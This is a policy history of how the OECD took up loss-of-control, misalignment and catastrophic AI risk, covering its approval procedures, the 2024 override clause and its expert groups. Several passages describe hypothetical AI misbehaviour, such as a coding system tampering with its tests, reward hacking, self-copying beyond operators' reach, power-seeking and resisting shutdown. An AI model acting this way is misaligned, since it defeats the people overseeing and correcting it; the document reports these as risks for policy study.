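# How catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk entered the OECD's work

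## How the OECD produces and approves its work on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body based in Paris. Its 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, use it to compare policies, gather statistics and agree on common standards in fields from taxation to education. It has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016. In May 2019 its members adopted the OECD AI Principles, which called for trustworthy AI but did not mention humans losing control of it. In 2023 OECD papers began to mention the risk of losing control, along with races between developers and catastrophic harm.

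The weight such a passage deserves depends on where it appears, because the OECD's name appears both on texts that all 38 governments accepted and on blog posts written by one employee.

Under the OECD's founding convention, its Council needs the agreement of all members to adopt either a binding Decision or a non-binding Recommendation, unless the members unanimously agree on another rule for a special case. A government that dislikes a text can abstain rather than block it, and the text then does not apply to that country. The AI Principles are a Recommendation. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains in its end pages that a Recommendation is a political commitment, which adherents are expected to do their best to carry out.

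Non-binding texts still have effects. OECD governments routinely examine one another's policies and publish the findings, a practice the OECD calls peer review, and a common standard gives the examiners a benchmark. The arrangement for AI is looser. A committee must report to the Council on how countries apply the Recommendation, within five years of its revision and at least every ten years after that. In the first such report, in 2024, the committee called the Recommendation a "significant and useful international reference" for national policymaking, but it was not a neutral judge because it had also proposed the Recommendation.

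Shared definitions probably matter more. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD does, and the G20 governments drew their AI principles from the OECD's in June 2019. Governments have a reason to argue over the OECD's non-binding wording because it can end up in laws that bind companies.

### Who takes part

The OECD's Council is made up of ambassadors from the member countries, together with the European Commission. Below it is the Digital Policy Committee, which appears in older papers under its previous name, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy. In 2022 the committee created the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), whose delegates are mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy. The OECD's page on the working party lists AI foresight among its tasks, so speculative subjects fall within its remit.

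The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, do most of the writing. Its AI staff belong to the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, which drafts papers and runs the groups of outside experts. The Strategic Foresight Unit, a separate team, studies possible long-term futures. It helps convene the Expert Group on AI Futures, which the OECD announced in 2023 to advise on AI's possible future benefits and risks.

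The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) makes this structure harder to follow. It began in 2020 as a separate initiative with fifteen founding members, and the OECD only hosted its secretariat. In 2023 its members failed to agree on a new hosting arrangement. According to GPAI's (2024) concept note on its future, a working group then offered them either a secretariat outside the OECD or a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. They chose the joint partnership in March 2024. The OECD (2024) announced it that July, with 44 countries taking part at the start.

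By 2026, GPAI's membership had grown to 46 countries and the European Union, according to the member list in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Eight of those countries are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All members take part on an equal footing, so India can delay a GPAI report just as the United States can, although India has no seat on the OECD Council and no say over a Council Recommendation.

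GPAI's main working body is the Plenary, which includes every member and approves publications by consensus. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's business but makes no decisions, and a ministerial council gives general direction. The division of work between GPAI and AIGO is unclear. The Recommendation still assigns follow-up work to AIGO, but an AI paper that the Secretariat published in February 2026 has a GPAI document code and includes thanks to GPAI delegates for their comments.

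Four outside bodies have a formal advisory role in the Digital Policy Committee's work:

- Business at OECD, also known as BIAC, for employers and industry
- the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), for labour
- the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), for civil society
- the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC), for the technical community

Business, unions, civil society and the technical community all nominate people to the expert groups. Business at OECD also sends members to the committee's twice-yearly meetings and to its working parties. In the GPAI Plenary, all four groups are observers, who can argue but cannot block decisions. To influence a text, they have to persuade the staff who draft it or a government that can refuse it.

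### Kinds of document, in order of authority

The OECD's highest-ranking text on AI is a Council Recommendation, which every member must accept or abstain on. The adopted text has no disclaimer, but the OECD prints it in a booklet with one, which states that opinions in the "additional material" do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. That material includes several pages of background, which describe a 2024 amendment under which people can override, repair or decommission a misbehaving AI system "by human interaction". The clause the Council adopted has "as needed" in place of those words. Quoting the background as the Council's position would therefore overstate what governments agreed about human control.

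Ministers adopt ministerial statements in their countries' names at a high-level meeting, and each statement commits only the governments it lists. The OECD describes such texts as setting general principles or long-term goals. An example from GPAI is its 2024 New Delhi declaration, in which ministers announced the partnership with the OECD. These statements have little need for a disclaimer because the governments write them themselves.

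The OECD Secretariat produces committee-approved reports, which circulate among delegations until a body of government delegates "declassifies" them, meaning that it permits publication. An OECD paper from November 2025 carries the usual notice that the Digital Policy Committee "approved and declassified" it and that the Secretariat prepared it for publication. Approval means that no delegation stopped the report, but it does not make every statement in it national policy.

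Working papers look similar but have much less official backing. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) carries a typical disclaimer that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or of OECD or GPAI member countries, that the opinions are the authors' own, and that the results are preliminary. It has no line recording committee approval, but it thanks nine delegations for their contributions, including those of India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. The paper is unofficial in the sense that governments have not endorsed it, although some of them may have read it closely.

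The OECD's Artificial Intelligence Papers series contains both policy papers and working papers, and the cover is a poor guide to which kind a paper is. *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, from November 2024, is a policy paper, and the 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues is a working paper. The OECD explicitly distinguishes the two types for its older Digital Economy Papers, where a committee declassifies policy reports, while working papers are used to share early knowledge.

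Summaries of expert meetings rank lower still. The Secretariat writes them, and no government body has to approve them. Under the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for its expert network, the groups are not official OECD bodies and cannot issue official guidance, and their members do not represent the organisation. The Secretariat may publish a summary without saying who said what.

Blog posts rank lowest and need no agreement from governments. The OECD's AI website has a blog, the AI Wonk, where experts and staff discuss current issues, usually with a note that the opinions are the authors' own. A post can bring the contents of a more authoritative document to more readers, as the OECD's *AI's potential futures* did for the November 2024 report, but it doesn't add to that document's authority.

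At a June 2024 meeting, the co-chairs of the Expert Group on AI Futures and the Secretariat proposed keeping formal publications for subjects on which views were aligned and the full support of OECD members would add the most. They proposed using blog posts and working papers for exploratory material that needed to come out quickly. The meeting summary (OECD, 2024) gives the debate over "loss of control" as an example of a disagreement that the group might lay out for policymakers. A contested subject is therefore likely to appear first in the documents with the least authority, largely regardless of how serious anyone thinks it is.

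### From an expert's remark to a Council text

Suppose an expert says on a video call of the Expert Group on AI Futures that governments should prepare for humans losing control of advanced AI systems.

The staff who write up the group's call are the first who can leave out a claim made on it. Government nominees also sit in the group and can speak against the claim. Under the terms of reference, one objection prevents "full consensus", while rough consensus needs only half the participants plus one. If the group reaches neither, the Secretariat can still use the discussion in a report, provided that it describes the disagreement neutrally. The report would then probably attribute the claim to "some experts".

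For a topic to appear in an approved GPAI report, it must first be included in the outline, which the Secretariat shows to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary. This is governments' first formal opportunity to ask for the topic's removal. It is also the easiest, because leaving a topic out of the outline avoids a later dispute over wording. The full draft then goes to the Plenary, whose members receive documents three weeks before a meeting. Approval requires consensus, so a single government can block the report's release until a sentence it objects to is removed.

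The Plenary may decide between meetings by written procedure, in which silence can count as consent, so a government can miss its chance to object. GPAI's ministers had from 26 to 28 June 2024 to comment on the final concept note for the merger, and the note would count as approved if none of them did.

A working paper does not go through the approval stage. Delegates may comment on the draft, but its named authors can keep a disputed sentence, and the disclaimer gives governments less reason to insist on removing it.

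Ministers do not have to use a report's language just because their delegates approved the report. If they wanted a sentence from it in a declaration, their officials would have to negotiate that sentence again, and any government could refuse to join unless it was removed.

A Council Recommendation requires even more steps. AIGO would have to include the sentence in a draft revision, the Digital Policy Committee would have to approve the draft, and the Council would have to adopt it. A member government can object at each stage. The process can be quick when members already agree. In 2023, the committee approved a new definition of "AI system" on 16 October and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The original Recommendation took about a year from the committee's decision to convene experts.

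Governments that object to a clause can sometimes ask for a qualifier instead of a deletion. In the Recommendation, mechanisms for overriding a harmful AI system should be in place "as appropriate", and measures to protect the integrity of information apply "where technically feasible". Such phrases let governments with quite different intentions accept the same clause. By the time a sentence about loss of control reaches the Council, it might refer only to "safety concerns".

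Because the Council decides by consensus, a topic may be missing from its texts because one determined government objected. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about what most governments think. If a text does include the topic, that is much stronger evidence, at least of what every government was willing to tolerate.

### The basic risk terms

The Recommendation defines five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors", but it does not define the four expressions central to the argument over extreme risk. Their ordinary meanings in AI policy are as follows.

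Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It could happen suddenly, if a system copied itself to computers its operators could not reach, or gradually, if institutions handed over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. The June 2024 meeting summary refers more mildly to humans "struggling to retain control" of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with human-level or greater ability across a broad range of settings.

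Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, if developers reward a programming system for passing tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, because the developers may notice the fault and shut the system down. Loss of control is a greater concern with systems capable enough to hide the fault or resist correction.

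Race dynamics arise when competition leads companies or countries to put speed before safety. Each developer might prefer to test for longer but expect a rival to release first if it does. Because these incentives cause the problem, it can persist even when everyone understands the risk.

Catastrophic harm means mass casualties, or economic or social damage of comparable size, whatever the cause. People could cause a catastrophe with an AI system that did exactly what they told it to do, for example by using it to design a pathogen. A company could also lose control of a minor system and suffer only a brief disruption. A mention of catastrophic harm in a document therefore does not by itself refer to loss of control.

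### Four questions for each document

Staff, outside experts or government negotiators may write an OECD document on AI, and each group works under different constraints. The acknowledgements page often gives more detail about who wrote a document than the cover does.

Who approved it? The answer may be the Council, a group of ministers, a committee or no government body at all.

A paper makes a stronger claim when it uses "loss of control" rather than "undesired behaviour", or when it states a view directly rather than attributing it to "some experts".

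Some OECD papers only describe a risk, while others recommend a law, a test or a threshold. The strength of the wording also varies. The Recommendation says in some places that governments "should" act and in others that they "should consider" acting, and a government can consider acting without changing anything.

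## The AI Principles of 2019 and their 2024 revision

All 38 OECD members have accepted the Recommendation on AI, as have eight other countries and the European Union. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019, changed one definition in November 2023, and revised the principles in May 2024. The 2024 revision added a clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems that behave in undesired ways, which is the part of the text most closely related to humans losing control of AI.

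### Drafting, 2018 to 2019

In May 2018 the body now called the Digital Policy Committee agreed to convene experts to work out principles for AI. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. Its acronym was AIGO, which the OECD later reused for the working party of government delegates. According to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the experts first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. They held four meetings, the last in February 2019.

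The experts' brief was partly commercial. Andrew Wyckoff's conference slides, *AI at the OECD* (2019), describe their mission as scoping principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI". They produced five principles for trustworthy AI, four recommendations on national policy and one on international co-operation, a structure the final text kept. Government delegates then turned the experts' work into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft in mid-March. The Council adopted it on 22 May, at its annual meeting of ministers. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first signatories as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

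The G20 took up the text within three weeks. According to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), G20 trade and digital economy ministers endorsed the OECD's principles on 9 June in a statement on "human centered" AI. G20 leaders followed later that month in Osaka. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members, and the speed suggests that governments with very different politics found little in the principles to disagree about.

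### What "trustworthy AI" meant in 2019

The five principles give the word "trustworthy" its meaning, as the Recommendation's opening list of definitions does not include it. A trustworthy system benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and democratic values, can be explained, works safely and securely, and has someone accountable for it.

Governments wanted such systems to prevent harm, but also because they worried that people who distrusted AI would not use it. In the preamble, the OECD Council described trust as "a key enabler of digital transformation" and hoped to make trustworthiness a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

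The 2019 principles dealt mostly with social and economic harms. The preamble listed economic shifts, competition, changes in the labour market, inequality, and effects on democracy, human rights, privacy and digital security. Principle 1.4, on safety, had a shorter list of risks for developers and operators to manage: privacy, digital security, safety and bias. *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, in which the OECD published the expert group's work, opens with the promise of higher productivity and lower costs, then turns to the "anxieties and ethical concerns" that AI was causing. The preamble acknowledged that future applications and their effects "may be hard to foresee" and proposed a well-informed public debate as the remedy.

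The main requirement of principle 1.4 was that AI systems should work appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" throughout their lives, whether in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. This is close to the language of product-safety law. A furniture maker should expect that someone will stand on a chair and build it accordingly, but isn't expected to remove every risk. Two further paragraphs covered systematic risk management and traceability, meaning records of a system's data, processes and decisions that allow people to work out what happened.

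The 2019 principles did not provide for stopping a system that had gone wrong. The text mentioned retiring a system only in its definition of an AI system's lifecycle, as a decision that could come at any point while the system was operating. Principle 1.2, on human-centred values, required safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", but their purpose was to protect rights and freedoms.

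### The new definition of November 2023

The 2019 definition of an AI system referred to human-defined objectives. Since November 2023 it has covered systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives". The newer wording describes machine learning better, since developers train a system on examples and it may end up pursuing an objective that nobody wrote down. It also allows for misalignment, because a system's objectives no longer have to be the ones people gave it.

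The OECD's stated purpose for the amendment, however, was technical accuracy, so it would be a stretch to treat it as a statement about misalignment. The OECD gave five aims: to clarify that objectives can be implicit, to recognise that both humans and machines can provide a system's input, to cover generative AI by adding "content" to the list of outputs, to replace "real" environments with "physical" ones, and to reflect that some systems keep changing after release. The committee also approved the wording two weeks before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit, so the summit's discussions of loss of control are unlikely to explain it. The definition only determines which systems the Recommendation covers and doesn't require anyone to make them safer.

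### What changed in May 2024

The larger revision came out of the five-year review that the Council ordered in 2019. The OECD (2024) published the results in its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Digital Policy Committee prepared for the Council. The evidence came from a survey of national AI policies, which governments update twice a year, and from a questionnaire that the OECD sent to AIGO delegates in December 2023.

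The committee reported progress on all ten principles and recommendations, using almost the same sentence for each. It had a database of 1,020 policy initiatives that governments in 70 jurisdictions had reported themselves, and 41 of the 46 countries then adhering to the Recommendation had a national AI strategy. These figures show that governments were working on AI policy, but not that the Recommendation was the cause or that any AI system became safer. Some governments told the OECD that they had trouble turning such general principles into practical measures.

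The committee concluded that the Recommendation was still "fit for purpose overall" but needed updating, mainly because of generative AI. The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the committee had already approved the revised text on 4 April, almost three weeks before the date on the report. EU governments had no reservations about the revised text, and ministers adopted it on 3 May.

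The 2024 revision kept the heading of Principle 1.4 but changed its text. The comparison below uses the wording ministers adopted, as printed in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Paragraph | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4(a) | Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, function appropriately even under foreseeable misuse, and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" | The same, except that the final words are now "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
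| 1.4(b) | AI actors should ensure traceability of datasets, processes and decisions | Traceability moves to principle 1.5. The new paragraph covers systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Mechanisms should ensure, "as appropriate", that people can override, repair or safely decommission them |
| 1.4(c) | AI actors should manage risks systematically at every phase, including risks to privacy, digital security and safety, and the risk of bias | Risk management moves to principle 1.5. The new paragraph covers mechanisms to protect the integrity of information, where technically feasible and with respect for freedom of expression |

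The committee moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4 to principle 1.5, on accountability, because it thought they applied to all the principles. This gave principle 1.5 much more weight. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) compares how 74 kinds of regulatory requirement from around the world match the old and new texts. Accountability's share rose to 32 percent under the new text, largely at the expense of principle 1.4.

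The move also made it less clear who is responsible. In 2019 both supporting paragraphs of principle 1.4 began with "AI actors", the OECD's term for the organisations and people who build, deploy or operate AI systems. The override clause states that mechanisms "should be in place" without specifying who should provide them. A general sentence at the start of the principles calls on all AI actors to carry them out according to their roles, but the clause leaves open whether a model's developer or the company using it must provide the means of shutting it down.

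The revision replaced "human determination" in principle 1.2 with "human agency and oversight", and extended the safeguards to cover uses outside a system's intended purpose and both intentional and unintentional misuse. This goes further than principle 1.4(a), which covers misuse only if it is foreseeable. The committee gave cyber-attacks and disinformation as examples of deliberate misuse, and attributed accidental misuse to human error, technical failure or unforeseen circumstances. In nearly all these cases, the danger comes from what people do with a system, so the new wording strengthens human oversight mainly as a check on other people.

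Giardini and Fritz counted three wholly new provisions in the 2024 text. Two concern false or misleading information, and the third is the override clause.

### The missing words

Neither the 2019 nor the 2024 version of the Recommendation contains the terms "loss of control", "catastrophic", "race", "misalignment" or "existential". The 2024 text comes closest to "control" where it suggests that governments consider a "controlled environment" for testing AI systems. The principles also contain no risk threshold, such as a level of capability above which extra safeguards would apply.

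A concern could have influenced the adopted text without being named in it, because the drafters preferred general terms that would not become dated. The OECD gave generative AI as the main reason for both revisions, yet the text does not contain the phrase "generative AI".

The Principles also do not substantively address race dynamics, in which competition might lead developers to cut back on safety testing. The preamble includes competition among the areas where AI may have uneven effects, but the recommendations to governments treat it as something to encourage. Governments should review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". The 2024 revision left that sentence unchanged. It added that governments should co-operate across borders so that companies don't face incompatible rules, which is a separate problem from race dynamics.

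The Principles also do little to address catastrophic harm. "Undue harm" could include mass casualties, but it could equally mean a wrongly refused loan. When governments rewrote the list of risks that AI actors should manage, they changed "bias" to "harmful bias" and added human rights, labour rights and intellectual property. They did not add very large harms, although the list was the obvious place to include them.

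### Where the override clause came from

The best evidence that the override clause is about loss of control is one paragraph in the committee's report to the Council. There the committee described the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems" as a key topic at the UK summit in November 2023 and at the summits then planned in Korea and France. For that reason, it wrote, principle 1.4 could refer to mechanisms for overriding, repairing or decommissioning AI systems.

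The committee, a body of government delegates, gave loss of control as its only specific reason for the clause in an official report. It could have justified the clause in other ways, for example by noting that manufacturers routinely recall faulty products.

The clause's wording is at least consistent with that reason. It lists "undesired behaviour" separately from harm, so it would apply to a system that ignored its operators' instructions even if the system had not yet harmed anyone. The clause also covers what the system does, whereas the new language in principle 1.2 is mostly about what users do.

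The reason is much harder to find outside that paragraph. The report's conclusion on principle 1.4 refers only to retiring systems that risk undue harm or show undesired behaviour, and its executive summary is no more specific. The OECD's (2024) press release on the revision listed the override clause first among the changes, under the heading of "safety concerns". The background pages printed with the Recommendation use the same phrase. They link to the report, but readers of the standard alone will not learn that loss of control had anything to do with the clause.

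### What the clause requires

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients most urgently need a scan, and after an update the system ranks elderly patients too low. Doctors can disregard its rankings, the supplier can correct the fault, or the hospital can withdraw the system and go back to ranking patients by hand. These steps would override, repair or decommission the system, as the clause provides. On this reading, the clause is an ordinary product safety provision, and applying it doesn't require anyone to consider AI escaping human control.

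The committee's examples of principle 1.4 in practice support it. They include the digital security of cars and home appliances, impact assessments for automated decisions in the Canadian government, and laws on self-driving vehicles in Austria, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom. But they show how countries had applied the 2019 wording, so they are better evidence of what governments had understood by AI safety until then than of what they meant by the new clause.

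The OECD's public explanations have a similar emphasis. The press release emphasised privacy, intellectual property, safety and the integrity of information, and its examples of real-world harm were discrimination, false information and the distortion of public debate and markets. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post on the update, said more explicitly that the principles deal with "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The post gives only its authors' opinions, and it is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the committee had justified a clause by citing a risk that many people would call hypothetical. The report is the better source on why the clause exists.

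The December 2023 questionnaire provides only limited evidence of what governments were worried about. The committee wrote that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI, followed by bias and risks to safety. But only seven respondents answered that question, by choosing five risks from a prepared list. Three of them named further risks, none of which was loss of control. In their answers on policy priorities, however, adherents rated aligning AI systems' objectives with human values as important, though they ranked it below governance and responsible use. One thought that more work might be needed to assess how well the principles dealt with risks from the most advanced systems. At least some governments were therefore considering these issues, but nothing suggests that they were a top concern for most.

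Another argument for the product-safety reading is that the clause relies on people still being able to intervene, so it would not help against a system already beyond their control.

A defender of the loss-of-control reading could answer that no rule can restore control once it is lost, so a sensible rule would require developers to keep the means of intervention working. The clause calls for mechanisms "to ensure" that people can override a system, which requires developers to achieve that result, not just try to. If a developer released a system that could resist shutdown, its mechanisms would no longer ensure that people could override it, and the developer would have fallen short of the standard.

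That is a fair interpretation, but not the only one the text allows. The phrase "as appropriate" lets governments and companies decide where such mechanisms belong, and most readers would accept an ordinary off switch as satisfying the clause. The Recommendation does not call for testing before release whether the switch would still work against a capable system that behaved unexpectedly. Its recommendations to governments do not address the subject.

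Concern about loss of control therefore explains why the committee proposed the clause, but governments accepted a general product-safety obligation. The vague wording probably made the clause easier to accept for governments that thought the alarm at the UK summit was overblown. Concern about loss of control did influence the OECD's standard in 2024, but the adopted text never mentions loss of control, so it would be wrong to say that all the adherents recognised it as a risk.

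Principle 1.4 had the same wording in the OECD's 2026 printing of the Recommendation. For scenarios it treated as hypothetical, the blog post pointed to a different part of the OECD's work, "scanning the horizon" for what might happen in the medium term.

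## How the secretariat and its expert group took up the subject, 2023 to 2024

OECD staff had been looking for emerging AI risks for well over a year by the time ministers adopted the override clause in May 2024. In March 2023, five speakers at an OECD conference on AI and work named misalignment and race dynamics among the top risks of the next ten years. The conference was part of a research programme on work, innovation, productivity and skills, which the German labour ministry supported.

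The speakers came from the AI company DeepMind, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, the World Privacy Forum, the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia and the labour ministry itself. The OECD's summary of the session, *AI Foresight*, lists six threats the speakers agreed on: misalignment, a race "among corporations and governments", poor transparency, public misconceptions about AI, worsening inequality, and failures that spread between connected systems.

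Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum raised the problem of AI companies racing each other. In her example, companies competing to build the best algorithm exploited patients' medical data, so the race came up at the OECD partly as a privacy problem. She also expected better language models to have fewer flaws, but thought people would find the remaining ones harder to spot. She proposed slowing progress and matching safeguards to the risk. Hamish Hobbs of Longview and Nicklas Lundblad of DeepMind spoke about misalignment and asked for new frameworks for more autonomous systems.

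In its takeaways from the session, the OECD described alignment and avoiding "perilous races to progress" as "the policy priorities" for AI's future. This wording is stronger than anything in the Recommendation, but it comes only from a summary of a panel discussion.

Nine OECD staff had heard about more extreme risks five months earlier, at a closed workshop with eleven outside experts. It took place on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as part of an OECD project called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks. According to the OECD's summary (OECD, 2023), participants agreed that AI could produce critical risks, possibly including existential ones, and that governments should pay attention to them.

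They based part of their case on faults researchers could already observe, such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly specified measure of success. Participants saw this as a small version of the problem that worried researchers studying artificial general intelligence (AGI). The participants expected the stakes to rise when developers combined large language models with reinforcement learning and let the resulting systems act on the internet. They also noted that nobody had a robust method for aligning such systems with human goals.

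Most of the specific dangers they listed were nevertheless about people and institutions: AI in weapons, mass manipulation, job losses, unreliable systems in power or chemical plants, and companies or governments using AI to gain power over citizens. They also acknowledged in their takeaways that there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are".

Their agreement counts for less because four of the eleven participants worked at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, and most of the others at organisations concerned with extreme risks or AI governance. The OECD acknowledged in a note to the participant list that this was an initial discussion focused on long-term risks and that it would seek broader input. The workshop still shows that OECD staff were interested in the subject before the generative AI boom and a year before the UK summit, though the summit may have given governments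 a reason to put an override clause in the Principles.

### The September 2023 paper

The concern reached the OECD's research papers on 18 September 2023, with *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* by Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill. The paper gave prominence to the familiar problems of labour market changes, copyright uncertainty, bias and disinformation. It also considered emergent behaviour, meaning tendencies or abilities that appear in a system without its developers deliberately building them in.

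They were cautious about emergent behaviour, describing it as fiercely debated and attributing the claims about it to recent AI safety research. They mentioned that it could lead to systemic harms and "collective disempowerment", in which people as a group would lose the ability to direct their own affairs.

The OECD's undated web page *Risks and Unknowns* lists the behaviours in question: "increased agency, power-seeking, and pursuing hidden sub-goals to achieve a core objective". The reasoning is that some intermediate steps are useful for almost any objective. A system told to maximise a company's sales might do better with more computing power, wider access to accounts and fewer interruptions from its operators. It could try to get all three even if nobody had programmed it to seek power.

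The page uses "might" and "could" throughout this passage, but it does not attribute the claims to anyone or mention that experts dispute them. Its account is therefore less qualified than the one in *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*. The most severe harm it mentions is disempowerment, and it does not refer to human extinction or existential risk. It describes the harms it mentions as a topic of the OECD's "ongoing" work on AI futures, which by the autumn of 2023 meant the Expert Group on AI Futures.

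### The co-chairs

Audrey Plonk, then head of the OECD's Digital Economy Policy Division, announced the group's three co-chairs on 19 April 2023 at a forum that AIGO held with the OECD's network of AI experts. Government delegates therefore knew who would lead the work three months before the group's public launch.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who directs its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, had the most developed argument of the three about control. According to the OECD (2023), he told the forum that he expected AGI to bring enormous benefits, including a tenfold increase in world GDP, but did not think that developers would reach it simply by building larger language models. He described the danger as a system pursuing an objective that people had specified wrongly.

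His technical answer was the "assistance game", in which developers program a system to act in people's interests but leave it uncertain about what those interests are. This uncertainty gives the system a reason to ask first, avoid drastic steps and accept being switched off, because the person switching it off may have information it lacks. If it were sure of its objective, it would have a reason to resist anyone who interfered.

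Russell also wanted to reverse the burden of proof in regulation. Governments usually allow a technology until someone shows it is unsafe, but he would have required developers to prove advanced AI systems safe first. Software could carry a mathematical proof of its safety, which the hardware would check. He pointed to aviation and nuclear power as fields where safety standards are already central.

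Russell's standard would have been far more demanding than the override clause. The experts at the 2022 workshop had warned that nobody understood deep learning systems well enough to ensure their reliability by traditional methods, so the standard, taken literally, would probably have kept the leading AI systems of 2023 off the market. Supporters might have accepted that result, but it helps to explain why governments did not adopt the standard.

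At the forum, Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, stressed the need to build human values into machines and said that people had to be proactive to keep control of AI. Her position overlapped with Russell's, but she did not make the same case for proof before use.

Michael Schönstein was a German official, first at the labour ministry and later in the Federal Chancellery. In the forum's exercise on imagined futures, the organisers gave him one in which narrow AI systems had made public services and workplaces extremely efficient. He saw it as a massive policy failure because machines were optimising decisions while people neglected human values and judgement. The scenario resembled a gradual loss of control, in which no system had escaped or disobeyed anyone. He also expected governments to struggle to find the skills and capacity to enforce new rights.

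The other two futures in the exercise were about personal assistants for everyone and the misuse of advanced AI. Some of the assistants committed fraud to maximise gains, a modest case of misalignment. None of the three futures was mainly about a powerful system that its operators could not stop, even though Russell had just given a speech on how to prevent that.

### The staff and their brief

Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI unit, was involved almost from start to finish. She helped present the OECD's work at the 2022 workshop, co-wrote the generative AI paper and opened several of the Expert Group's meetings. By November 2024 she was acting head of the OECD division responsible for AI. Jamie Berryhill, an analyst on her team, co-wrote the paper and presented the survey that the group used to choose its priorities.

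Hobbs connected the Secretariat with organisations that specialise in catastrophic risk. At the 2022 workshop, the OECD listed him as a policy adviser at Longview, and by the following spring he was also advising the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. He moderated the April discussion of AI futures, turned the survey results into scenarios, and was later the first author named on the OECD's 2026 working paper on AI trajectories.

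The OECD's participant lists disclosed both Hobbs's OECD role and his post at Longview, an outside philanthropy. A critic could still reasonably object that someone with an outside post had unusual influence over the OECD's agenda, though Hobbs worked with co-chairs and other staff who had no Longview affiliation. His involvement helps explain how the ideas spread, but it does not show that Longview decided what the OECD published.

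The Strategic Foresight Unit also changed leaders. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who had headed the unit when he helped convene the 2022 workshop, attended the Expert Group's first meeting as an independent expert. By then, Rafał Kierzenkowski was the OECD's senior counsellor for strategic foresight. In 2024 he introduced a forecasting exercise that the unit had developed with the forecasting company Hypermind. It would compare experts' estimates of the probabilities of future AI benefits and risks with those of "superforecasters", people with good forecasting records who need not know much about AI.

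The group's concept note gave these staff a broad brief. The OECD asked for advice on milestones in advanced AI, medium- and long-term benefits and risks, policies, and "best practices in AI safety". It also wanted the group to consider the possible arrival of AGI. The OECD conceded that experts disagreed about how likely AGI was and when it might come, but claimed "broad consensus" that governments should plan for it and reduce its risks well in advance. The group's own members soon gave reasons to doubt that the consensus was so broad.

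The group was to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, but between July 2023 and March 2025 it held seven official meetings, about half as many as planned. Besides summaries of its meetings, it was to contribute to a survey of existing research and a "capstone" report containing policy recommendations.

### The first meetings and the survey

Prospective members had already disagreed at a roundtable on 31 May 2023, which the OECD convened after the G7 asked for its help on generative AI. The OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023) includes conflicting written contributions, all unsigned. One advised governments to require developers to test their systems for "dangerous capabilities and alignment", on the grounds that the possible harm was too great to rely on voluntary measures. Another warned regulators not to let AI "panic" displace flexible rules.

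The co-chairs launched the group in a post on the OECD's AI website on 12 July. Their table of possible benefits and risks included an "inability to control superhuman intelligence", alongside disinformation, inequality and the loss of human diversity. That phrase was blunter than the wording governments approved the following year.

The group met for the first time the next day, with 54 members from at least 21 countries. Its participants included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, and people from the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also took part, as did people from the AI Now Institute and Access Now, which have focused more on the power of technology companies and on digital rights. The mix was much broader than at the 2022 workshop, which made easy agreement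 on extreme risks less likely.

Members differed over whether AGI was possible, whether it might threaten human existence, and how much time to spend on such questions when narrower systems were already causing harm. One wanted the group to narrow the gap between estimates of existential risk, so that governments could act. The members agreed not to force a consensus. The OECD's list of points on which opinions converged included a call for faster international agreements on current and future harms, but also a complaint from some experts that governments tended to regulate hypothetical harms too early.

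The survey let the group set priorities without settling these arguments. It began in August 2023 with 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions). Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability, meaning how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it. Berryhill's team also measured how much members' scores differed.

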